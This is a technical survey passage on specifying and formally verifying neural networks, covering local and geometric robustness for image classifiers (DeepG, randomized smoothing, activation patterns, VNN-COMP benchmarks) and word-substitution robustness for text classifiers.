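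Another of his examples is harder to specify. A network that tracks footballers should not place a player on the right of the pitch in one frame and on the left in the next. At 25 frames per second, a player running at 10 metres per second covers 0.4 metres between frames, so one could require that the reported position never move further than that. This is only reasonable if the second picture was taken just after the first, since even a perfect network would violate the requirement on two arbitrary pictures. The requirement therefore needs a precondition that describes consecutive frames, and the definition for that is missing too.

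Bukhari and colleagues suggest a similar extension, labelling the left and right edges of the track as well as the centre, which would permit more interesting constraints. For instance, one could require the predicted centre to lie between the predicted edges in every picture. A network could satisfy this and still be wrong about all three positions, so such requirements catch contradictions but miss mistakes that are consistent with each other.

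### Labelled pictures as a specification

Another reply is that the training data is already a specification. Each labelled picture gives the correct answer for one input, and training fits the network to all of them. Mozumder and colleagues similarly describe the data as examples of an unknown target function. The ACAS Xu table, after all, was also a finite list of inputs and answers.

The ACAS Xu table and a collection of labelled pictures differ in what lies between their examples. A point halfway between two neighbouring entries in the table is another possible encounter, with an intermediate distance and angle, and the right advice is usually similar. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure with two faint cars in it. A picture of one car in the intermediate position has different pixel values, which the data do not show. The labelled pictures therefore leave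 open what the network should do on any new picture, which is what verification is supposed to settle.

Researchers on a project summarised by Imperial College London call this "the problem of the missing spec". They write that a network is only as good as its data, and that without a clear specification it is difficult even to say what counts as a bug. Labelled data can usefully show that a network is wrong about a particular picture, but it cannot serve as the precondition of a proof about other pictures without an added assumption, such as that nearby pictures have the same label.

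### Requirements over something other than pixels

The driving rule is easy to state once someone has described the scene. Mozumder and colleagues use a scene graph, which lists the objects around the car and the relations between them. The precondition is true if the graph places the car in lane 1 and another car in front of it in the same lane, between 7 and 10 metres away. A few lines of code can check this. All seven driving rules in their study take this form, including one that requires the network to slow down at a red or yellow light.

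In 2018, Seshia and colleagues named the space of such descriptions the semantic feature space. They treat the picture as rendered from a description. People can then write the requirement in their own vocabulary, as they did for ACAS Xu.

Applying the rule to a particular picture still requires the hard step of connecting the picture with its description. Mozumder and colleagues use existing software and learned models for this, and generate test pictures from the rule. A simulator works in the opposite direction, producing the picture from the description. In both cases, any guarantee is only as reliable as the connection between the two.

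### How much of "impossible" survives

One version of the claim is strictly true, regardless of the number of pixels or whether anyone can define a vehicle. Suppose thick fog completely hides a car 9 metres ahead. The camera may then record the same picture as it would on an empty road. The precondition of the driving rule is true in one case and false in the other, so no formula over the pixels can be right in both. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a similar problem in practice, a fatal crash after which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky.

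Mozumder and colleagues phrased the rule in terms of the road, but a requirement on the network alone can only refer to what the camera shows. An engineer can replace "a vehicle is within 10 metres" with "a vehicle is visibly within 10 metres". This makes the requirement fair, because the network cannot react to something that left no trace in its input. It also makes the requirement weaker than the law and dependent on human judgement again, because someone has to decide how faint an outline can be and still count as visible.

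Writing a formula for this weaker precondition is impractical, though not shown to be impossible. Nobody has written one in a decade of complaints about its absence, and the people who would need one resort to training instead. The same holds for any requirement that mentions vehicles, lanes or pedestrians and is meant to cover most of the pictures in which they appear. This judgement does not apply to requirements on the answers alone, or to requirements on small regions around pictures that a person has already labelled.

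## Handwritten digits and robustness around known examples

Researchers often test local robustness first on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. No one has a formula for which images show a seven, but a person can look at an image and label it as a 7. The specification applies that label to every image within the chosen distance of the original, assuming that such small changes never turn a seven into anything else.

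### Image robustness in the verification competition

Ten of the 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition concern the robustness of image-processing networks, according to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. Eight allow small changes to the pixels of stored pictures, such as photographs, road signs and digits. The other two allow slight camera movements and slanted digits.

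Twelve benchmarks cover other subjects, including the ACAS Xu properties, several controllers, a power grid, database software, a sentence classifier and artificial problems that test the verifiers themselves. Of the remaining two, one reuses older queries about both images and aircraft, and the other concerns malware but has no description.

The ten image benchmarks account for 1,147 of the 3,373 individual queries, about a third. The sentence classifier's 1,080 queries also check robustness around known examples, which brings the share to two thirds. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed 16 benchmarks in the main track, five of them on image robustness. The teams that build the verifiers vote on what enters this track, and in 2026 they promoted four older image benchmarks from the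 second track.

These numbers only partly support the claim that verification has settled for local robustness. People who verify image networks mostly specify nothing else, but those who verify controllers write many other properties. None of the twelve other benchmarks specifies, in terms of pixels, how a network should respond to what a picture shows. Two of them involve pictures, but a learned generator produces these from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle or the position of an aircraft.

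### What a proof around one picture covers

A network can be locally robust and still wrong. Suppose it classifies a badly written seven as a 1 and gives the same answer for every image within 0.05 of it. A verifier can correctly prove that the network is robust there, because the definition of local robustness only compares the network's answers with each other. Several of the benchmarks avoid this problem by requiring the label that a person gave instead of the network's own answer.

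Even then, it is hard to prove robustness for a high share of images, as the 2026 report shows for six networks trained specifically to make robustness provable. Four of them classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network trained for a radius of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier proved the correct answer robust for 66.0%. The same kind of network trained for 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the correct answer was proved robust for 35.5%. Engineers who want larger neighbourhoods currently have to accept this lower accuracy.

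Each proof also covers only images within a given radius of one stored picture. The road-sign benchmark has 45 queries, which check three photographs for each of three networks at five radii. Proving all 45 would establish nothing about a tenth photograph of the same signs.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distance between MNIST images with the same label, taking the largest change in any pixel. In every class, even the two closest images were clearly more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius used in the 2021 competition. Proofs at that radius around all the training images would therefore have covered 0% of the test images.

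A larger radius doesn't solve this. Geng and colleagues took one test image of a 1 and found the closest training image. They then found an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, that the network classifies as an 8. The test image was farther away than 0.2, so any neighbourhood of the training image large enough to include the test image would also include the misclassified version and therefore not be robust.

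### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

Distances between pixel values correspond poorly to what people see. If a digit 1 is drawn as a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels on its left edge black and 20 on its right edge white. When distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel, the original and shifted images are as far apart as two images can be, so a neighbourhood around the original that includes the shifted digit also includes every other image.

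The problem is worse when distance is the sum of all pixel changes. The shifted digit is then at distance 40, while adding a white bar of ten pixels at the top of the stroke turns the 1 into a 7 at distance 10. Any radius that includes the harmless shift therefore also includes the 7, and a proof of robustness at that radius would show that the network classifies this 7 as a 1.

The largest-change distance has a similar limit. A uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible image. At that radius, the neighbourhoods of a 1 and a 7 both contain the grey image, and no network can classify it as both digits. Problems can start at smaller radii, because a radius of 0.4 is enough to erase any stroke with a brightness of 0.4 or less.

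Tramèr and colleagues (2020) make this objection more generally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A large neighbourhood can contain images that people label differently, so the property itself can be wrong. They call such images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change. A verifier cannot report them because they satisfy the property.

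At small radii, the property can be wrong in the opposite way, by forbidding acceptable answers. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that a leading verifier found for MNIST networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05. In one case, the original image is a 0 that also resembles a 6, and the network reads the altered version as a 6. A person would accept either answer, but the specification counts 6 as an error.

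For one network at the smaller radius, they checked all 695 counterexamples by hand and counted 79, or 11%, in which the network's answer was acceptable (they state 12.86%, which doesn't match the counts). For a CIFAR-10 network, the answer was acceptable in 35 of 615, about 6%. Most counterexamples at these radii are therefore real errors, and the specification is wrong mainly for images that were already ambiguous.

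### Output conditions that fit the task better

One remedy for ambiguous images is to permit more than one answer. Afzal and colleagues ran nine other classifiers on each MNIST image and generally accepted every label that at least three of them gave. The network then had to give one of these labels for every image in the neighbourhood. For the network they had checked by hand, the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307, and the number of acceptable answers the verifier reported as errors fell from 79 to 22.

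The improvement is modest, and the specification now depends partly on other networks, which are an imperfect substitute for human judgment. When Afzal and colleagues first used nine classifiers to sort the 695 counterexamples, the classifiers missed 44 of the 79 that a person would have accepted.

A specification can also account for how much an error matters. Suppose a program reads two handwritten digits and adds them. Reading a 7 as an 8 makes the sum wrong by 1, while reading a 1 as a 7 makes it wrong by 6, but local robustness treats both errors alike. It would be more useful to require that the sum is never off by more than 1.

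If the network returns a probability for each digit, the requirement can use the expected value. If the network assigns an image of a 7 a probability of 0.8 of being a 7 and 0.2 of being a 1, the expected value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, an error of 1.2. Networks usually compute such probabilities from their scores with exponentials, so the condition is not linear in the scores, and a simple comparison between two outputs cannot express it. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin et al., 2019) extended verification to conditions of this kind, including a bound on the error of a sum of handwritten digits.

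Both proposals change only the postcondition. The precondition is still a small region around a labelled image, so the proofs don't cover any more new digits than before.

### Robustness everywhere

Global robustness does without stored examples and compares all pairs of nearby inputs:

for all x and x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′)

Requiring a classifier to give the same label to any two images within distance ε of each other is far too strong. Suppose ε is 0.1 and distance means the largest change in any pixel. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, ten equal steps are enough to turn any image of a 1 into any image of a 7. The label cannot change at any step, so both images must get the same label. The same argument applies to any two images, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label meets the requirement.

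Restricting the requirement to realistic inputs would exclude the images halfway through such a fade, but we lack a definition of a realistic picture.

A usable version must allow the answer to change somewhere. One option is to limit how fast the scores change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each may move by at most 0.2 when the image moves by 0.1, the score for the digit 1 can still fall from 1 to 0, and the score for 7 rise from 0 to 1, within ten such steps. Another option is to require a stable answer only where the highest score leads by some margin. Both conditions apply to every array of pixels and can be stated without labels, so neither can establish that any answer is correct.

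### Patterns of active units

To cover new images, Geng and colleagues describe a class by which ReLU units in the trained network are on and which are off, rather than by conditions on the pixels. A unit is on when its value is positive. Images of the same digit can have very different pixel values and still switch many of the same units on and off.

The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running the network on every training image with that label and counting how often each unit is on. With a threshold of 99%, for example, a unit that is on for at least 99% of these images must be on in the pattern, and a unit that is on for at most 1% must be off. All other units can be on or off. A new image follows the pattern if every unit with a required state is in that state.

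The smallest example is a network with six units that separates twenty points into two classes. Eight of the ten points in one class put the units in the states on, off, off, on, off, on. The other two differ only in the second unit, so the pattern for this class fixes five units and leaves the second free.

The verifier, Marabou, must then prove that the network labels every input that follows the pattern as a 1. For a unit that must be on, Geng and colleagues replace the ReLU operation with the plain weighted sum and require that this sum is not negative. A unit that must be off always returns zero. Marabou searches for an input that meets all these conditions but gives another digit a score at least as high as the score for the digit 1. Fixing the units also makes the search easier, because Marabou no longer has to consider both states of each.

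The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as the results for the digit 1 show:

| Threshold | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

A lower threshold fixes more units, so fewer images follow the pattern. At 100%, the pattern is too loose, because Marabou found images within 0.2 of one particular 1 that follow it but that the network labels as another digit. At 99%, Marabou proved the property over the entire input space, without any reference image. Marabou also helped to prove that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

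This is the source of the 84% in the paper's abstract. It is the share of test images of a single digit, 959 of 1,135, although the abstract presents it as a share of the MNIST data. At the same threshold, the ten patterns together fit 7,815 of the 10,000 test images, or 78%, but a pattern can fit many images without being provable. For one image of a 9, Marabou found an input within 0.3 that follows the pattern for 9 but for which the network scores 4 at least as high as 9. The pattern for 9 therefore does not guarantee the answer on that network.

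The results on CIFAR-10 are weaker. No unit in the network behaves the same way for all training images of a class, so there is no 100% pattern. Geng and colleagues had to combine lower thresholds with a neighbourhood around a stored photograph. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual radius for this benchmark, they obtained proofs for three of seven photographs, each excluding only one wrong class.

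### Smaller patterns

A pattern extracted by counting includes every unit that is consistent enough, whether or not the proof needs it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns that fix as few units as possible. A pattern that fixes fewer units admits more inputs, so its proof covers more of them.

The most careful of the three methods removes one unit at a time, uses the verifier Marabou to check whether the property still holds, and restores the unit if it doesn't. This requires a verifier call for every unit, which is slow for a large network. The second method uses random sampling to reduce the number of calls. The third uses known adversarial examples to estimate which units are essential, and calls the verifier only at the end.

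The gain can be measured on ACAS Xu, where the correct region is known. For a head-on encounter, the researchers considered the region where the advice is "weak left". Boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of this region. A pattern extracted from the same three points covered 10.61%, and one extracted from the whole region covered 26.36%. Removing unnecessary units from the pattern raised this to 32.43%. Even the best pattern leaves about two thirds of the region unproved, on a network with only five inputs. The researchers also estimated small patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but current verifiers cannot check them.

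### Judging a network by its own patterns

Geng and colleagues suggest in the first paper that the pattern for the digit 1 could serve as a candidate machine-checkable definition of that digit. But the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to check. If someone had swapped the labels of ones and sevens before training, the network would have learned to call a one "7", the pattern for "7" would fit images of ones, and the proof could still succeed.

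Marabou proves a relation between the units inside the network and its output, but it does not prove that an image that follows the pattern shows a 1. Static could also follow the pattern, and the network would then provably label it as a 1.

People contribute only the labels on the training and test images. Nobody used the test images to extract the pattern, so the fact that 959 ones and no other digits follow it is independent evidence that the pattern fits the digit. This evidence still has the usual limits of testing. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows a verified pattern for 1, although their counts for the 99% threshold include no such image. They consider the label faulty because the image also looks like a 1 to people. When a label conflicts with a pattern in this way, a person has to look at the image and decide.

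The gain over local robustness is also smaller than the coverage suggests. The network still classifies the altered image at distance 0.2 as an 8, but that image falls outside the new precondition. Checking whether a new image follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which also reveals the network's answer. The proof therefore adds no information about the answer for any single image.

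The pattern could still be useful as a filter that accepts an answer only if the image activates the network in the usual way for that digit. The filter would catch adversarial images that don't match the pattern, such as the one the network read as an 8. At the 99% threshold, it would also reject 176 of the 1,135 genuine 1s in the test set.

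## Rotated and shifted images, and robustness to changes that keep the meaning

A small box around a stored image leaves out a digit moved by one pixel, and it lets in noise that no pen or camera would produce. Researchers can avoid both problems by naming the change they have in mind and writing it into the precondition. For a picture x and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the property is:

for all θ from −10° to 10°, f(rotate(x, θ)) = f(x)

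Rotating a picture should leave the correct answer unchanged. The same is true of other semantic transformations, such as shifting, scaling, slanting, and changing the brightness or contrast. The parameter of a rotation is its angle θ. Whoever writes the specification chooses the picture, the transformation and the range of the parameter, and usually supplies the correct label. A proof still covers only versions of one stored picture, but their pixel values can differ greatly from the original's.

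### One angle instead of 784 pixels

In a box around a 28-by-28 image of a digit, each of the 784 pixels can vary independently. When the digit rotates, the angle alone determines all 784 values. If each image is a point in 784-dimensional space, the box is a solid block and the rotated digits form a curve.

The images made by rotating a digit form a curved line in pixel space. The point halfway between a 1 turned 10 degrees to the left and the same 1 turned 10 degrees to the right is the average of the two images, which shows two faint crossed strokes, not a rotated 1. Fast verifiers work with convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their points, so any such region that contains both rotated digits also contains the crossed strokes.

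The values of single pixels also change irregularly. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns by 10 degrees. The pixel changes from black to white to grey as different parts of the sign pass over it.

Testing every rotation angle is impossible because there are infinitely many, but whole-pixel shifts can be tested one by one. If a digit may move by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, there are only 5 × 5 = 25 versions, and running the network on each of them shows whether it is robust to these shifts, without a verifier. This no longer works if the digit may also move by fractions of a pixel.

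Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, say that computing the exact set of rotated images is intractable. The usual solution is to enclose the curved line of rotated images in a region that a verifier can handle and prove the property for the whole region. The proof also covers the rotated images, since the region contains them. But if the proof fails, the cause may be an image in the region that no rotation can produce.

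### Why the bounds have to mention the angle

The simplest region gives each pixel its own range, but this discards the information that all pixels depend on the same parameter. Suppose a picture consists of stripes one pixel wide, alternating between brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and moves to the right by t pixels, where t goes from 0 to 0.5. Each pixel then mixes its own old value with that of its left neighbour. Two adjacent pixels become

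p = 0.2 + 0.6t and q = 0.8 − 0.6t

As one gets brighter, the other gets darker by the same amount, so p + q is always 1. p ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and q from 0.5 to 0.8. A verifier that uses only these ranges has to allow any sum from 0.7 to 1.3.

Suppose a unit in the network computes max(p + q − 1.1, 0). Its output is 0 for every shift, but a verifier that uses separate ranges for p and q must allow for outputs up to 0.2. Such errors add up over hundreds of pixels and several layers. If the verifier instead receives each pixel's limits as linear formulas in t, it can add the formulas. The terms 0.6t and −0.6t cancel, so p + q is exactly 1 and the unit's output is 0.

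The stripes are a convenient case because their values are linear in t. Under rotation, each pixel's value follows a curve, so a tool has to find one line that stays below the curve and another that stays above it.

### How DeepG finds the lines

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that finds these lines. The reviewers for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, thought it appeared to be the first tool that could verify non-trivial combinations of such transformations.

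To compute each pixel of the rotated image, the program rotates the pixel's position back by the same angle and looks up the value there in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer ones count more. If white is 1 and black is 0, a point a quarter of the way from a white column to a black one gets the value 0.75.

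Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of a handwritten digit, with angles from 0 to 45 degrees, or about 0.785 radians. DeepG first samples a few angles φ and computes the pixel's value at each:

| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then finds the line that lies on or below all five points and is as close to them as possible on average. This line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, touches the first and last points. It is not yet a valid lower limit, because at angle 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

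DeepG next bounds how far the line rises above the true curve anywhere in the range. It doesn't need to check every angle because it also computes a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. In the typical figures Cohen and colleagues give for MNIST, the gap changes by at most 29 per radian. If a program divides one degree into 250 pieces and checks the middle of each, the gap elsewhere can be larger by only about 0.001.

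In the example, the search returns a maximum violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG therefore lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the curve at every angle. The upper line works the same way. More samples bring the first line closer to the best possible one, but the final shift makes it valid. After repeating this for every pixel, DeepG passes the lines to an existing verifier, DeepPoly.

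### What DeepG proved

Balunović and colleagues took 100 random test images from each of three collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and discarded those that the network already misclassified. They also applied 100 random transformations to each image to try to cause misclassifications. The table shows five of their ten experiments.

| Images and range | Broken by random changes | Proved with separate ranges | Proved with DeepG |
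|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5°, small changes in brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |

Random attacks succeed on 10.8% of the rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, DeepG proves 87.8% robust, and the remaining 1.4% are undecided. For the combined transformation on MNIST, no random attack succeeds, but two thirds of the images have no proof of robustness. The specification is equally clear in both cases, so the difficulty on MNIST is in verifying it.

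These networks have 9,618 units for the two grey-scale collections and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. The largest network tested has 558,000 units. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG's lines led to proofs for 82.2% of the images this largest network classified correctly, but the network's accuracy was only 40.2%, and the verifier took almost half an hour per image.

For an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way, robustness to shifts of up to two pixels could be proved for 12% of images. Adding shifted copies to the training data raised this to 46.5%, and combining that with training against small adversarial changes to the pixels raised it to 77%.

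### Faster proofs, and a moving camera

Cohen and colleagues rewrote DeepG's calculations so that a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once. Their tool, Super-DeepG, adds the transformation to the network as an extra first layer, so the resulting network takes an angle as its input. This again moves part of the specification into the network.

For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, DeepG needed 211 seconds per image on their hardware, and Super-DeepG needed 0.4. Both divided the range into 1-degree pieces and proved the property for all 98 of the 100 images that the network classified correctly. With 6-degree pieces, there were only 86 proofs, because a straight line fits a longer piece of a curve less closely.

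On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG proved that a network was robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees for 65 of 100 images. The network had classified 74 of the 100 correctly, so Super-DeepG succeeded on 88% of those, the same share as in 2019. The gain for this property is therefore in speed, which also makes larger problems feasible. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees for 18 of 100 images, using a network that classified 59 correctly and had no special training for rotation.

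In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) instead keep the crude separate ranges and make the pieces tiny. For CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues ran this method with pieces of 0.0002 degrees, or 100,000 pieces for the whole range. It verified 63% of images, in about a second each, on a network trained for the purpose. On the network without that training, it verified at most 23%, however small the pieces.

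Dividing the range takes a lot of computation when there are several parameters. With ten pieces per parameter, a shift in two directions has 100 combinations. A moving camera has six parameters, three for its position and three for its orientation, which gives a million combinations.

Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended the method to such movements. They derived a formula for how a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, looks from the new position. The formula assumes that the lens is known and that nothing blocks the camera's view of the surface. It accounts for perspective, which rotating the picture does not, so the near side of a sign grows more than the far side.

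They varied one parameter at a time on networks from the verification competition. They proved that 76% of the digit images keep the correct label when the camera turns sideways by up to 1 degree. The proven share fell to 25% for up to 5 degrees and to zero for up to 10. They could not prove this for any of 100 traffic sign pictures under any of the six movements.

Durand and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the networks are vulnerable. They may well be right, but the lack of a proof doesn't establish that. On the traffic signs, 178 proof attempts ran out of time. In other cases, the verifier may have found an image that fits between the lines but that no camera movement could produce.

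They also tested a network that reports whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could prove that the network's answer stays the same for 16% of test images when the camera moves by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turns by up to 1 degree. The network was not trained for robustness.

### Guarantees based on random samples

None of these proofs covers a classifier for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) covers one, but its guarantee is probabilistic. It uses randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier that applies random changes to a picture many times, runs the original network on each version and returns the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this new classifier, not to the original network.

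For brightness, the reasoning is short. Suppose the random changes add a constant to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. On these versions, the network answers "cat" at least 90% of the time and gives any other answer at most 10% of the time. If someone brightens the original picture by b, the bell curve moves by b. As long as b is small compared with 0.3, the old and new random versions overlap so much that "cat" must remain the most frequent answer. The exact condition is

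|b| < (0.3 / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) ≈ 0.38

where Φ⁻¹(0.9), about 1.28, is the number of standard deviations from the centre below which 90% of a bell curve lies. The calculation never looks inside the network, so it works for networks of any size.

The method relies on the fact that two brightness changes in a row amount to a single larger one. Rotations lack this property, because the program interpolates each time it rotates a picture, so turning it by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30 degrees once. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with random pixel noise. They rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles and calculate for each how much the pixel values can change before the answer might change. Then they prove that the picture at every angle in between differs from one they checked by no more than this amount.

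The guarantee differs from DeepG's in two ways. First, it can be false, because the 90% in the example is an estimate from thousands of random versions. Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of this. Second, it applies to the smoothed classifier, so relying on it requires running the network many times for each picture.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was correct and had a guarantee for 30.4% of 500 test images. For brightness changes of up to 40%, the figure was 70.0%, which is impressive because an attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%. The benefit is less clear for scaling by up to 30%, where the smoothed classifier had a guarantee for 26.4% of images and withstood the strongest attack on 36.4%, while the ordinary network withstood it on 49.8%. The ordinary network has no guarantee against a better attack, but getting one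 here meant withstanding the strongest attack on 13.4 percentage points fewer images.

### Changes without a formula

Rotation has an exact formula, but many other changes that affect photographs do not. When sunlight moves across a room, shadows shift, surfaces reflect differently, and the result depends on objects outside the picture. For such changes, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose learning the set of changed pictures from examples.

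Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network that learns from pairs of pictures, such as the same room under two kinds of light. After training, one part of the network takes a picture and a short list of numbers and produces a changed version of the picture. Different numbers give different changes, so limits on the numbers define a perturbation set, just as limits on the angle do for rotation. They also define measures of how well the set fits real changed pictures, and apply the approach to lighting changes and common image corruptions.

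The learned numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the height of the sun. An expert can discuss a requirement like "rotation between −10 and 10 degrees", but "within distance 1 in the learned space" only has meaning through the examples. The set may also leave out real lighting conditions that the examples did not include, and a guarantee for the set does not cover those conditions. The specification therefore depends partly on the quality of the collected pictures.

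### Who sets the range

Balunović and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees, and Li and colleagues by up to 50. The task of reading digits gives no reason to choose either limit. Yet the limit affects both how useful a proof is and how often one succeeds, as the fall from 76% to zero for the turning camera shows.

The specification must also state less visible choices, such as what fills the empty corners of a rotated picture. Li and colleagues paint everything outside a central circle black. Durand and colleagues, for a camera turning by up to 2.5 degrees, obtained proofs for 34% of CIFAR-10 images when they filled the gaps with black and 42% when they repeated or mirrored the picture's edges.

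A specification can also cover a range of changes so wide that people could hardly read some of the changed images. Li and colleagues blurred MNIST digits, which are 28 pixels wide, with a bell curve whose standard deviation goes up to 6 pixels. At the maximum blur, two equal parallel lines less than 12 pixels apart merge into one, so the holes in an 8 disappear. A person could hardly read such a digit, yet the smoothed classifier was correct and had a guarantee for 90.6% of images. The pixel values still contain faint differences that a network can use, but it is hard to see why a specification should require a network to classify such images correctly.

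Hu and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive the limits from human performance instead. Their principle is that a change that does not stop people from recognising what a picture shows should not stop the network either. For blur, one could show people increasingly blurred pictures and set the limit where their answers start to get worse. Others could repeat this measurement, and a network that failed within the limit would be failing at something people can do.

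Setting such a limit still requires deciding how much worse is too much, and the limit describes an average. If people read most digits correctly after a 30-degree turn, some badly written ones may already be unreadable at 10 degrees, so a specification that applies one limit to every picture would be wrong for those. Human performance is also a poor guide when a machine has to do better than people, for instance when driving in fog.

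For a camera on a vehicle, engineers can sometimes take the range to verify from the equipment. If the mounting can be off by 1 degree, they verify errors of up to 1 degree. The parameters that Durand and colleagues use make this possible because they are in metres and degrees.

### When the change alters the correct answer

This assumes that the transformation doesn't change the correct label. Li and colleagues give the example of a car, which is still a car after being rotated 10 degrees. But a 6 rotated 180 degrees is a 9. If the property covered every angle, it would require the network to classify this 9 as a 6, and a verifier that proved the property would be proving that the network makes this mistake.

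Limiting the range to 30 degrees avoids this case but perhaps not all others. Many people write a 7 with a short bar and a long stroke that leans to the right. If this 7 is turned anticlockwise by 25 degrees, the long stroke stands upright and the bar slopes down to the left from its top, which is how many people write a 1. The safe range therefore depends on the digit and even on the handwriting. A 0 looks much the same upside down, so a range that is safe for every 7 would be needlessly narrow for a 0.

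Whether a change keeps the meaning also depends on the task. Suppose a picture shows a round road sign with an arrow pointing straight up. Rotating the picture doesn't matter to a network that only detects signs, but for a network that reads them, a quarter turn clockwise changes "straight on" into "turn right". If the car ahead moves sideways in a picture, it is still a car, but it may now be in a different lane, in which case the rule against accelerating no longer applies.

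In some of these cases, the answer should change in a particular way. The network for the Lego road returns the position of the centre of the path. If the whole picture moves five columns to the right, the reported centre should do the same, at least while the path stays in view. An engineer can state this requirement without a formula for what a path looks like.

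## Film reviews and chatbots, and what can be specified for text

Replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym is the closest text equivalent of slightly rotating a photograph. Neither change should affect the correct answer. A program can compute the rotated image exactly, but no formula gives a word's synonyms. Text also can't be changed slightly in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter, because any change to a word turns it into a different word.

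### Close in letters, in numbers and in meaning

Robustness needs a measure of distance, and the obvious ones work badly for text. "The plot is now clear" and "The plot is not clear" differ by one letter but mean opposite things, while "superb" and "excellent" share only the letter "e" but mean almost the same. Counting changed words doesn't help either, since adding "not" changes only one word but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

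Networks usually turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding or word vector, and training tends to put words with similar uses close together. This helps with finding synonyms, but "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors can be close too. For *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took their lists of synonyms from vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push opposites apart.

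Vectors also make the embedding gap harder to close. For ACAS Xu, anyone can reverse the conversion from physical units into the network's numbers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that this is impossible for text because most vectors don't correspond to any sentence. A verifier may therefore report a counterexample that isn't a sentence. It may also prove a property for a box of vectors that contains only one sentence, the one at its centre.

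### One film review in 3.7 quadrillion versions

Suppose a film review has twenty words and each word has five acceptable substitutes. Each position then has six options, counting the original word, so the review has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take 116 years. Real reviews are longer, and in a study by Jia and colleagues, the median review from the film website IMDB had 10³¹ versions.

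They required a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative to be right about all of them:

for all x′ with x′ᵢ in S(x, i) at every position i, f(x′) is the correct label of x

Here x is the original review, x′ᵢ is the word at position i in the altered version, and S(x, i) is the list of words allowed there, including the original word. The perturbation set is finite, and twenty short lists describe it completely.

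A proof can cover every version at once. Suppose a very simple classifier gives each word one score, averages the scores and calls the review positive if the average is above zero. The lowest average any version can reach comes from choosing the lowest-scoring of the six options at each of the twenty positions. If that average is above zero, the classifier calls all 3.7 quadrillion versions positive, and proving this takes only 120 scores.

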